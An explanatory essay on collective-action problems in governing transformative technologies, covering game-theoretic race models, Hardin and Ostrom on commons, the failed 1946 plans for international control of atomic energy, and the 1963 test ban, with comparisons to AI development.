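# Collective-Action Failures in Governing Transformative Technologies

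## Collective-action problems and the claim that engineering is not the hard part

A collective-action problem arises when each actor does what is best for itself and the combined result is worse for everyone. In overfishing, for example, each boat gains by catching more fish today, but together the boats deplete the stock. Scientists and philosophers have applied the idea to transformative technologies, those powerful enough to remake or endanger whole societies, such as nuclear weapons, engineered organisms and artificial intelligence (AI). Many of them hold that getting people to act together and choose wisely is a harder part of living with such technologies than the engineering.

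Albert Einstein made two early versions of the claim. At a Princeton meeting in January 1946, someone asked him why people who could discover the structure of the atom could not devise the political means to keep it from destroying them. Grenville Clark recalled his answer as "Politics is more difficult than physics" in a letter to the New York Times nine years later, quoted by Today in Science History. Teaching Social Studies' *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War* reports that Einstein, as chair of the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which he helped found in 1946, said humanity would need "a substantially new manner of thinking" to survive.

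The two remarks sound alike but make different claims. If politics is the obstacle, the difficulty is coordination, which means getting several actors to keep to a common plan, even one that some are tempted to break. If people need a new way of thinking, the difficulty is one of values or wisdom, and describing a problem of technology chiefly in those terms gives it a moral framing. Either claim can be true without the other. Decent, cautious people may run two rival laboratories and still race because neither group can see what the other is doing. For the reverse case, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that people alive today can burn fuel and leave most of the damage to people not yet born. Restraint would not make the living better off, so they have no collective-action problem to solve among themselves, and if they carry on, they lack concern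 for the people who will bear the damage.

The remedies also differ. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), took people's desires as given and proposed a sovereign strong enough to make cheating unprofitable. Socrates, in Plato's *Republic*, sought to change those desires through understanding. He held that people who understood that justice is part of their own good would stop wanting to cheat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Hobbesian remedy external and the Socratic one internal. Arguments about whether dangerous technology requires better institutions or better people are mostly arguments between these two remedies.

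### Two developers and four numbers

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute. The name comes from a story the mathematician Albert Tucker added, in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners to testify against each other.

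Two companies developing the same powerful technology can face the same dilemma as the prisoners. Each can be careful and test at length before release, or it can race. The first number in each cell is company A's payoff and the second is company B's.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 from care and 4 from racing. If B races, A gets 1 from care and 2 from racing. Racing is better by one unit in both cases, so A races. B reasons the same way, so each gets 2, though each would have gotten 3 if both had been careful. Both racing is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only its own move.

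Trust does not help here. Suppose A believes B will be careful with probability *p*. A then expects 1 + 2*p* from being careful and 2 + 2*p* from racing. Racing is still better by one unit even if A is certain that B will be careful.

If the lone racer's payoff falls from 4 to 2.5 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes an assurance problem, or stag hunt, in which each player wants to cooperate if, and only if, the other does. The name comes from a fable in which two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can desert and catch a hare alone. If B is careful, A now does best to be careful too, since 3 beats 2.5. If B races, A still does best to race. Mutual care is therefore now an equilibrium, and mutual racing remains one.

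In this game, enough trust in the other developer makes care the better choice. A expects 1 + 2*p* from care, as before, but only 2 + 0.5*p* from racing, so care is better when *p* is above two-thirds. At even odds, racing is still better, by 2.25 to 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) calls an equilibrium with this property "risk-dominant": a player with no idea what the other will do should choose it, although both would prefer the alternative. Two developers who both want to be careful can therefore end up racing because each doubts the other. Verification, which lets parties check that the others are keeping an agreement, may be enough to prevent this. In the original dilemma, verification achieves nothing without a penalty.

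Many things could reduce the lone racer's gain by 1.5 units. A regulator could fine the company, the company could learn that an accident would ruin it before anyone else, or its engineers could be ashamed to release something untested. The payoffs are the same in each case, so game theory can be used to calculate how much the gain must shrink, but not to decide whether to rely on laws, better information or better people.

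Not every race has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, de Neufville and Baum (2021) distinguish situations where individual and collective interests diverge from those where they converge, as when companies settle on a common platform. They argue that a race to build AI is dangerous when a developer's interest in speed conflicts with everyone's interest in safety, and that some races might simply bring useful systems sooner. The formal models of AI races depend heavily on which payoffs real developers face, and that is an empirical question.

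### Public goods and Olson's large groups

With more than two players, the problem is usually how to supply a public good, such as clean air or national defence. It is hard to keep people who don't pay for a public good from enjoying it, and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. Free riding means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it.

A simple public goods game shows the temptation to free ride. Ten players start with 10 units each. Whatever they contribute to a common fund is tripled and shared equally among all ten. A player who contributes 10 units creates 30 but gets only 3 back. If everyone contributes everything, each player finishes with 30 units, compared with 10 if nobody contributes. But a player who contributes nothing while the other nine contribute everything finishes with 37. With a hundred players, the contributor's own return on 10 units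 falls from 3 units to 0.3.

David Hume had recognised by 1740 that cooperation is harder in large groups. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, he wrote, because each knows that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand neighbours will each look for an excuse to leave the work to the others. The economist Mancur Olson developed this observation into a general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that large groups of rational, self-interested people would not organise to pursue a common interest unless somebody coerced them or gave them a private reason to join, such as the cheap insurance some trade unions offer. Large groups therefore under-provide public goods, and a compact minority can often prevail over a scattered majority. Olson's argument contradicted political scientists of the time, who tended to assume that people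 with a common interest would organise to pursue it.

However, the number of players is not quite the right measure of how hard cooperation is. Brennan and Brooks, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argue that on a more realistic analysis the incentive to defect does not depend on group size. Each player's share shrinks in the game above because the players divide a pot, but clean air is not divided that way. Olson left open whether middle-sized groups would cooperate, and Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, stresses that he defined such groups by how noticeable each member's actions are. By that standard, the few states with nuclear weapons, or the few companies training the most capable AI models, should find cooperation easier than a thousand farmers would, provided that they can see what the others are doing. The billions of people who bear the risks, by contrast,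 form a large, scattered group.

### Hardin's herdsmen

People who say that a problem of technology is really a moral one most often cite an essay by the biologist Garrett Hardin. In *Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) began with J. B. Wiesner and H. F. York's conclusion that the nuclear arms race had no technical solution, and asked what kind of problem that might be. He defined a technical solution as one that "requires a change only in the techniques of the natural sciences", with little or no change in values or morality. His example of a problem without one was noughts and crosses, in which a player can beat an opponent who understands the game only by cheating or violence.

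Hardin's main illustration was a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from its sale, which Hardin valued at nearly +1, but all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so he bears only a fraction of −1. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. A gain of 1 and a total loss of 1 would leave the group no worse off, however, so the tragedy requires damage greater than the gain. If there are ten herdsmen and an extra animal does 5 units of damage, its owner gains 1 and bears half a unit of the damage, while the group suffers a net loss of 4. Pollution is the same problem in reverse. Users put waste into the commons because their share of the harm is smaller than the cost of cleaning up.

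Hardin spends two sections of *The tragedy of the commons* (1968) attacking appeals to conscience, although the essay's subtitle alone would suggest that he makes one. The index record preserves the subtitle from *Science*, which says that the population problem "requires a fundamental extension in morality".

Hardin's long-run objection was that conscience eliminates itself. If people are asked to have fewer children for the common good, those who comply will leave fewer descendants than those who ignore the request. If children take after their parents, by genes or by upbringing, each generation will be less responsive than the last. Hardin thought the argument applied to any commons. Among competing firms, the same selection would happen without generations if the less scrupulous firms grew faster. His short-run objection was psychological. A person who hears an appeal to conscience receives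 two messages: that society will condemn anyone who refuses, and that it will privately think anyone who agrees a simpleton for standing aside while others help themselves. Hardin saw talk of responsibility without sanctions as an attempt to get something for nothing.

Hardin wanted "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by a majority of the people affected, which is Hobbes's remedy adopted by vote. Nobody relies on appeals to responsibility to stop bank robbery. Cities ration parking with meters and fines, and people grumble about compulsory taxes but accept them because voluntary ones would favour those with no conscience. The moral extension seems to require that people see that the rightness of an act depends on circumstances, and that they come to accept the rules that follow. Killing a bison for its tongue, for example, was not wasteful when the herds were vast, but is appalling when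 only a few thousand remain. Hardin relied on education to show people why such rules are necessary. In his scheme, values help get the institution adopted, and the institution then restrains people.

Hardin's real subject was population, and critics have strongly attacked that side of the essay. In 1967 some thirty countries had affirmed that families alone should decide how many children to have, a right Hardin flatly denied. He asked what a welfare state should do about a religion, race or class that bred to increase its power, and he suggested that in a just system the biologically fitter would inherit more property. Critics see eugenics in such passages and say that compulsory limits on births would license abuse. Birth rates have since fallen across most of the world, in most countries without compulsion. None of this undermines the herdsman's arithmetic, but Hardin's long-run case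 against relying on conscience is weaker because it depends on a forecast about who will have the most children.

### Ostrom's reply

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, accepted that Hardin's trap exists but denied that everyone on a commons is in it. She first examined the coercion that his followers recommended. In her model, two herders earn 10 units each if both hold back and nothing if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. A central agency that fines every cheat 2 units makes holding back the better choice whatever the other herder does. Ostrom then showed that this result depends on accurate information, by letting the agency miss some cheats and fine some honest herders. Cheating gains a herder 1 unit, so a fine of 2 deters it only if the agency is at least 50 percentage points more likely to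 fine a cheat than an honest herder. If the agency fines seven in ten cheats and three in ten honest herders, both herders go back to overgrazing.

Her larger objection was that the prisoners in the story cannot change the rules of their game, whereas people who share a pasture often can. She collected cases in which users had changed the rules without a state running the resource or private owners dividing it, such as mountain meadows in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. In one Philippine federation, nine irrigation associations maintained a dam of poles, mats, sand and rock that the river damaged every year. In 1980 their members supplied about 16,000 days of unpaid and sometimes dangerous labour. Working members were required to work about 39 days each on average, and attendance was about 94 per cent.

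The rules varied greatly from place to place. Ostrom found the resemblance one level up, in eight "design principles":

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what users may take is in keeping with what they must contribute.
3. Most of those who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
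5. Penalties depend on the seriousness and circumstances of the offence, and usually start low.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside governments let the users organise.
8. Larger systems have several layers of organisation, one nested inside another.

Ostrom called the list speculative, and she had picked these cases because they had lasted. But her book also examines failures, including fisheries in Turkey and Sri Lanka. The Ostrom Workshop at Indiana University reports on its page *Ostrom Design Principles* that failed commons usually lack these features.

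Cooperation depends heavily on monitoring, and good rules make monitoring easy. Where farmers take turns with the water, the next in line waits at the gate for the last one to finish, so neither can take extra time unseen. In some of the Spanish systems, the guards keep part of the fines. Each user can then promise to keep the rules as long as most others do, and can check whether they are. Monitoring thus provides the assurance that users need to cooperate in an assurance problem.

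Neighbours in these villages also shared a past, expected their grandchildren to farm the same land, and valued a reputation for honesty. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka broke the rules of the common forest, but the commons survived because people took only what they desperately needed. Ostrom nevertheless concluded that reputation and shared norms alone were not enough to keep cooperation stable over the long run. If they had been enough, the villagers would not have kept paying for guards. In Shiwa, another Japanese village, breaking a single dike during a severe drought could have done great harm, and even the guards were strongly tempted to do it. So all the adult men patrolled every night and watched one another.

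Some of the best evidence that engineering is the easier part comes from the same line of research. Ostrom, Burger and colleagues (1999), in *Revisiting the Commons*, compared 97 farmer-owned irrigation systems in Nepal with 21 government-owned ones. The government systems had headworks of concrete and steel, while the farmers' were made of mud, stone and trees. Yet at the far end of the canals, where water is hardest to deliver, the farmers' systems achieved a cropping intensity of 237 per cent (two full harvests a year would be 200), against 182 per cent for the government's. Government ownership and modern headworks were both associated with worse water delivery, even after allowing for size, slope and other sources of water. One new system, Chiregad, replaced five that farmers had built. Its designers studied the engineering but ignored the farmers' rules, and it never supplied water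 consistently to more than two of the villages.

Grassland in Inner Asia followed a similar pattern. Russia and China had put herders into state collectives, and China later divided pasture among households, while Mongolia let herders keep moving their animals between shared seasonal pastures. About three-quarters of the Russian section had degraded, compared with more than a third of the Chinese section and a tenth of the Mongolian. Although neither comparison is a controlled experiment, they are enough to refute the view that only a state or a private owner can save a commons. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), makes the same case, drawing on large studies of irrigation and forests.

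### From villages to rival states

It is doubtful how far any of this carries over to governments with weapons programmes, and Ostrom and colleagues acknowledged the difficulty even for environmental problems. Having more participants makes rules harder to agree and enforce, and differences of culture and wealth make shared interests harder to find. Change comes so fast that past lessons stop applying. Villagers who ruined a pasture could once move to another, but "there is no place to move" from a ruined planet. Technology can help with some of this by making it easier to observe what others do, so part of the coordination problem is itself an engineering problem. People must still decide what to do with the information.

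Rivalry makes cooperation harder. An irrigator at the gate can see the water, but rivals cannot easily see inside each other's weapons laboratories. Small first penalties make sense when a first offence leaves the others with a little less grass, but much less sense when it could lose them a war. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, calls the dangerous cheat a "foul-dealer". If every party but one disarms, the holdout can subjugate the rest and leave them worse off than if nobody had disarmed. The conditional trust that held the villages together is much riskier against such an opponent.

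Hardin's remedy is also hard to apply to states. A majority of herdsmen can vote to fine the minority, but a majority of states ordinarily cannot bind a state that refuses to sign a treaty, and one government can hold out for special privileges before it joins. Because no world government can compel them, states need self-enforcing treaties, in which each party gains by joining and complying.

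## The failed plan for international control of atomic energy, 1944–1946

The United States and the Soviet Union spent the second half of 1946 arguing over a treaty to control atomic energy, and by the end of the year the attempt had failed. Only the United States had the bomb, and influential people in Washington seriously considered giving it up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, count the negotiations as a rare moment when great powers discussed how to avoid an arms race in a new technology.

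### From Bohr's appeals to the United Nations

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr worked with the British team on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. He began arguing for international control more than a year before the first test. In May 1944 he warned Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, that the weapon would change how states dealt and competed with one another (*Bohr Letter to Churchill*, 1944). In July he prepared a memorandum for President Roosevelt. He wanted the Western allies to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on control, with a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security. He did not explain how inspection would work or what would happen to existing weapons.

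Bohr thought the timing mattered most, and in 1944 nobody yet had a bomb to surrender. According to an account in The New York Review of Books, he had friends among Soviet physicists and felt sure that the wartime alliance would not outlast the war. In a later letter to the United Nations, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, he recalled hoping that early talks among the allies would create enough confidence to help with their other disputes.

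Bohr met Roosevelt in August and left believing he had made an impression. On 19 September Roosevelt and Churchill signed a short paper on "tube alloys", their code name for the bomb. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) records that they rejected a proposal to tell the world about the project and seek an international agreement, and that they wanted enquiries made about Bohr.

That same month Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of American wartime science, estimated that the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years. They proposed free exchange of scientific information and an international body with access to every atomic laboratory and plant. OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, reports that the proposal never reached Roosevelt. Secrecy kept almost everyone else from thinking about the problem until August 1945, when the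 United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946. The State Department then needed a proposal, and a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, gave the work to five consultants: the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, three industrial executives and David Lilienthal, chairman of a public power authority. They expected only to list the options, but after seven weeks they agreed on a plan, which Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) set out in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

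### Why inspection was not enough

The consultants started with the idea of outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to enforce the ban, but they unanimously abandoned it. Most people who thought about the bomb in 1945 wanted such a ban.

The main difficulty was that atomic energy is dual use, with both civilian and military applications. Mining uranium, enriching it and running a reactor are steps towards both electricity and a bomb. If every country may take these steps for peaceful purposes, only its intentions distinguish a country preparing for war from its neighbours, and inspectors cannot measure intentions. Inspectors would have to follow the material through every stage and understand each plant as well as its operators did. They could hardly look for a factory that used a process unknown to them.

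The consultants worried even more about the people involved. A single gas-diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists and probably students were working. Americans would hate this as much as anyone. Good scientists would not want such dreary work, and the consultants feared it would attract the kind of man who had joined the squads that enforced Prohibition.

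Suspicion also created an assurance problem. A government that doubts its rival's good faith has a strong reason to start a secret programme of its own. Barnard and colleagues thought that inspection alone would deepen such doubts, because every visit would challenge the inspected country's good faith.

### How the Atomic Development Authority would have worked

The consultants proposed to take the dangerous work away from states. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium, mine and refine both, and run the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. It alone would do research on atomic explosives. Such a monopoly was conceivable because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and the consultants believed that rich deposits were few. They included thorium, which yields explosive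 material only with the help of uranium, in case some uranium escaped control. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers, run small research reactors and, under licence, produce some atomic power.

Under the plan, only the Authority could mine uranium, so anyone else who opened a mine would break the treaty. Barnard and colleagues called such an act a "red light". An inspector would not have to find out what the mine was for. Irrigators who take turns at the gate have much the same advantage, since they can see a breach without judging anyone's motives. Many of the inspectors would be the Authority's researchers and engineers, who would know the newest methods because they had helped invent them.

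The Authority would have no army capable of defending its plants against the countries around them, so the consultants wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance". If one government seized the plants on its soil, it would gain little, because other countries would have similar plants within reach and the seizure would warn them. This part of the plan came closest to being self-enforcing. But it would also put plants that could make a bomb in countries that otherwise had no means of making one, and if the United Nations collapsed, several of those countries might arm at once.

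To leave room for national and private power stations, the consultants relied on "denatured" fuel. Operators would mix the fissile material with another isotope of the same element, which chemical methods cannot remove. The mixture would still run a reactor but would not readily explode. The consultants therefore thought that about half of all atomic power could stay outside the Authority's monopoly. They admitted that a determined country could separate the isotopes, though this would be difficult and require a large plant. They estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons.

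Critics attacked the idea of denaturing almost at once, and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, called in twelve of the project's scientists. Their statement appeared in April as a State Department press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They estimated that reversing the denaturing would take a country one to three years if it had to build a separation plant first, and some months if it already had one. Some denatured material could still make a weapon, though a much weaker one. They added that the consultants had never proposed to rely on denaturing alone. Zaidi and Dafoe are more critical, writing that it is not technically possible to make fissile material safe from dangerous use.

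Denaturing would thus only have delayed bomb-making, but the plan needed to prevent it. Without effective denaturing, the Authority would have had to take over nearly all atomic power or go back to inspecting national reactors, which the consultants had set out to avoid. By the 1950s uranium had also turned out to be more abundant than the consultants had believed, and Summerscales (2026) notes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that controlling the mines was no longer workable. These technical problems would probably have troubled the Authority within a decade, but the negotiations broke down over other issues before anyone could try the plan.

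### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

In March 1946 President Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States at the commission, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch declined to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and presented his own version of their plan on 14 June. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered with a rival plan five days later.

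| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uranium mines** | The Authority owns and runs them | Private companies run them, and the Authority licenses or inspects | States keep them |
| **First step** | The Authority takes control of raw materials | Surveyors examine Soviet resources | States ban atomic weapons |
| **American bombs** | The United States gives them up in stages, on a schedule still to be negotiated | The United States gives them up last | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
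| **Punishment** | No fixed penalty | "Immediate, swift, and sure", with no veto | Each state punishes violators under its own laws, and the veto stays |

Baruch damaged the best part of the design by letting private companies mine uranium. A new mine would no longer be proof of a treaty violation, and inspectors would again have to find out what the uranium was for. Gromyko's plan did not solve this problem either. He proposed one committee to exchange scientific information and another to see that states kept the agreement, both under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block any action.

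### Who would move first

Any plan had to take the world from one atomic power to none, and somebody had to take the first step. The consultants treated the order of the steps as a separate matter and left it to the diplomats. They wrote that it "may be decisive for the acceptability of the international controls" but would not affect whether the controls worked. They also reassured American readers that if the scheme collapsed at any point during the transition, the United States would still be ahead in atomic weapons. It could go on making bombs after the Authority opened, until a date that nobody had set. The State Department published all this in March 1946, so Soviet officials could read these reassurances too.

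Under the sequence Baruch proposed, the Soviet Union would first reveal its uranium and its atomic facilities. The United States could then withdraw with that information and keep its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made the same objection in 1946. He said that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

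Information of this kind cannot be taken back, and it could have shown American bombers where to strike. The fear was plausible, since several American generals favoured a preventive war, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow a choice between the Baruch Plan and atomic attack. Stalin also opposed letting any foreign inspectors into the country, and openness might have weakened his regime.

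Gromyko's proposed sequence instead put the risk on the United States, which would have to destroy its bombs within three months with no reliable way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was building some. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, and its planners counted on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. Even negotiating was risky, because Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a capable rival's five-year programme by as much as a year. The Americans also had a small stockpile to hide. One war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs, when the country had about seven.

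Smaller and more equal steps might have helped, but the two sides had very different things to trade. Zaidi and Dafoe draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman to identify a deeper obstacle. Inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack. The diplomats failed partly because they lacked the technology to avoid this problem in 1946, when learning about a secret plant generally meant sending people into the country. Summerscales notes that satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling later made it possible to watch some nuclear activities from outside.

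### What the veto was worth

Baruch cared most about punishing violations. He insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to use its veto to escape a penalty for breaking the atomic treaty. The Soviet Union refused because it expected to be outvoted in a council full of American allies, where the veto was its only protection.

The dispute over the veto had little practical importance. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all pointed out that the only serious penalty for a great power building bombs was war, or the threat of it. If the Soviet Union broke the treaty, its veto could not stop other countries from acting, and abolishing the veto would not have made war against it any easier. Baruch was trying to give the United Nations the powers of Hobbes's sovereign when it had no force of its own to back them. He had also told the American public so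 often that abolishing the veto was essential that he had little room to compromise.

In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a refusal. By then both great powers were negotiating mainly for show. Truman had lost interest by the middle of the year, and Baruch's team preferred no agreement to one that required further concessions. Historians believe that the Soviet government never expected its own plan to succeed and valued the talks as propaganda and perhaps as a source of information. The commission admitted a stalemate in May 1948 and suspended its discussions in November 1949, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress.

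Both countries had worked on bombs throughout. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe report fewer than 20 warheads in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. Britain, France and China had all tested weapons by 1964. In 1957 governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities but does not own the world's uranium or run its dangerous plants. Only later treaties limited the weapons themselves.

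### Whether anyone missed a chance

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that there were more than enough causes for the plan to fail. Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials thought their atomic monopoly too useful to surrender. The two governments were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and neither could safely verify the other's promises. Clearer thinking and better diplomacy in 1945 or 1946 would probably not have been enough. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only in a very different world, for instance one in which Stalin had died in autumn 1945 or the two sides had been equal in both atomic and conventional forces.

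Oppenheimer put more of the blame on Washington. In 1948 he called Soviet non-cooperation a "most essential part" of the explanation but asked why the United States had done no better in a matter so important to it. Summerscales reports that Oppenheimer faulted American leaders for relying on United Nations forums that lacked real diplomatic power instead of approaching Moscow at the highest level. He also thought they had preached openness while guarding their secrets. He considered the Baruch Plan a negotiating position that could never have been the basis for an agreement. Soviet officials had shown a cautious interest in the consultants' version before Baruch revised it.

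These two accounts imply different games. If Oppenheimer was right, the two governments may have faced an assurance problem, and a better approach might have built the trust they lacked. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, each government preferred to have the bomb whatever the other did, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Zaidi and Dafoe have the stronger evidence for 1946. But the American preference rested partly on a mistaken estimate. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four. Soviet economic output in 1946 was about 14 times the cost of the Manhattan Project, according to a calculation that Zaidi and Dafoe credit to Carl Shulman. If American officials had expected to lose their monopoly by 1949, they would have had more reason to trade it away, though Stalin would still have had to want the trade.

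Bohr's 1944 proposal to tell Stalin about the bomb project is harder to dismiss. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were still allies, and Stalin had not yet fully committed to building a bomb. Soviet spies were already learning about the project, so telling him would have given away little. But Bohr had no plan for verification, and Stalin already disliked foreign inspectors. Any chance of international control was probably small, and Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the proposal without trying it.

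Zaidi and Dafoe give two cautions about their study. First, historians have written much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, which matters because the case for inevitability depends heavily on Stalin. Second, the study covers a single case, and they accept that one large shock could have changed the outcome, which is somewhat at odds with calling the failure overdetermined. They advise readers to learn more from how people reasoned and behaved than from how the effort ended.

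Zaidi and Dafoe chose the case for its bearing on AI but list many differences. Private companies develop most AI, whereas governments controlled early atomic work. AI already has wide economic uses, costs less to start developing, and is harder to verify from outside. Its accident risks are harder to see and probably harder to manage, and the public has seen no demonstration of the danger comparable to the destruction of a city. A country with enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back gains little from having more, but they see no similar point of diminishing returns for AI. These differences would make an international authority harder to build for AI than for uranium. But they also wrote in 2021 that AI research was more open than atomic research had been, and that today's great powers know more about one another and have less directly opposed interests than Truman's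 America and Stalin's Soviet Union did.

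## Limits on nuclear weapons from the 1963 test ban to 2026

After the Baruch Plan failed, the nuclear powers kept their bombs but slowly agreed to limits on them. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing everywhere except underground. Wiesner and York (1964), in *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban*, explained why they wanted to go further. Both had helped build the American arsenal. Wiesner had been President Kennedy's science adviser, and York had run the Livermore weapons laboratory before becoming the Pentagon's chief scientist. They wrote that the arms race had brought both sides "steadily increasing military power and steadily decreasing national security", and that this dilemma had no technical solution. Hardin took his question about the commons from that sentence. Wiesner was campaigning for Lyndon Johnson at the time, but nearly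 all of the argument is about engineering.

### Why stronger forces made both sides less safe

Military planners cannot rule out a surprise attack, whatever they think of the other side's morals, so they must make sure that enough of their missiles would survive one to strike back. They can put missiles in hardened silos or submarines, but the surest method is to build more. Their rivals have the same worry and also build more. American forces grew stronger throughout the 1950s and early 1960s, yet the number of American casualties a Soviet attack could have caused rose from millions in the early 1950s to tens of millions by the late 1950s and around 100 million by 1964, and the Soviet Union was in an even worse position.

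Better defences could not reverse this. In the Battle of Britain the defenders won by shooting down about one attacker in ten, because a bomber that survived only ten trips could not do enough damage with ordinary explosives. But if an attacker has 1,000 nuclear missiles for 100 targets, a defence that destroys 900 still lets through an average of one per target, which is enough to ruin the country.

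Defenders also start late, since they must first know what they are trying to stop. In the early 1950s the United States began building Sage, a vast network of radars and computers meant to stop bombers. By the time it was due to be finished, Soviet missiles could have destroyed its few vital centres and cleared the way for the bombers. The Pentagon gave up Nike-Zeus, a system for shooting down missiles, after designers of offensive missiles answered it with decoys and multiple warheads before it was deployed. Wiesner and York observed that work on defences was the best way to get people to invent methods of defeating them. A perfect defence would have been more dangerous still, because its owner could attack without fear of retaliation. Even a large programme of civilian shelters might look like preparation for a first strike.

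In this argument, security is measured by the damage an attack could do, but it also depends on how likely an attack is. Submarines that an enemy cannot find are a purely technical improvement, and they make a first strike much less tempting, but they would not protect cities if deterrence failed.

### Why a test ban looked safe

A ban is easier to keep when cheating brings little gain, and Wiesner and York argued that neither side would gain much from more tests. Testing mainly helps designers get a bigger explosion from a warhead of a given weight. Against a city, the extra power is wasted, and the outcome depends on whether the missile works. If each missile is 80 per cent reliable, the chance of destroying the city is 80 per cent with one missile and 96 per cent with two, whether the bombs are large or small.

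A more powerful bomb is more effective against a buried silo, but the radius of destruction grows only with the cube root of the explosive yield, so doubling the radius takes eight times the yield. Engineers can get the same benefit by halving the distance by which the missile typically misses, which requires no nuclear explosion. Further tests would not help much with defence either, because the unsolved problems were in radar, computing and guidance. Wiesner and York thought that a Soviet expert could have written almost the same paper.

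In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, argued that only energetic testing "in all environments" could give the United States superiority in nuclear technology (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). Governments later acted as though the Chiefs were right, and both superpowers kept developing new weapons. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week.

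### Why the ban stopped at the ground

Fallout made atmospheric tests unpopular and easy to detect. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific, about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to a crew member's death. A later American government study tentatively concluded that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Fallout drifts across borders, where other countries can collect it. Explosions in the air also produce sound and radio waves that instruments can detect from great distances, and explosions in the ocean produce sound waves in the water.

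A deep underground test leaves only seismic waves, and these can look like an earthquake. In 1958 experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to tell the two apart. They relied on the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move upwards at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it moves downwards at some of them. This first movement is hard to read in small events, and the experts had data from only one underground nuclear test. Western experts also did not want the Soviet Union to staff the stations that monitored its own territory, because switching a few wires at a station would make an upward movement look like a downward one.

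The experts agreed on a network of about 170 land stations, which they expected to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, which Soviet experts estimated at about 20 a year and American experts at about 100. The three governments stopped testing that autumn while they negotiated, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks.

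By then the dispute had narrowed to the number of inspections. American officials first wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory, then 8 to 10. By 1963 they insisted on seven and the Soviet Union would accept three, according to a later statement in the Congressional Record. If 100 events a year were suspicious and inspectors chose among them at random, seven inspections would give them a 7 per cent chance of visiting the site of a single secret test and three would give them a 3 per cent chance, neither of which is much of a deterrent. Better seismology could have made up for fewer inspections, because if it cut the number of suspicious events to ten, even three inspections would give a 30 per cent chance.

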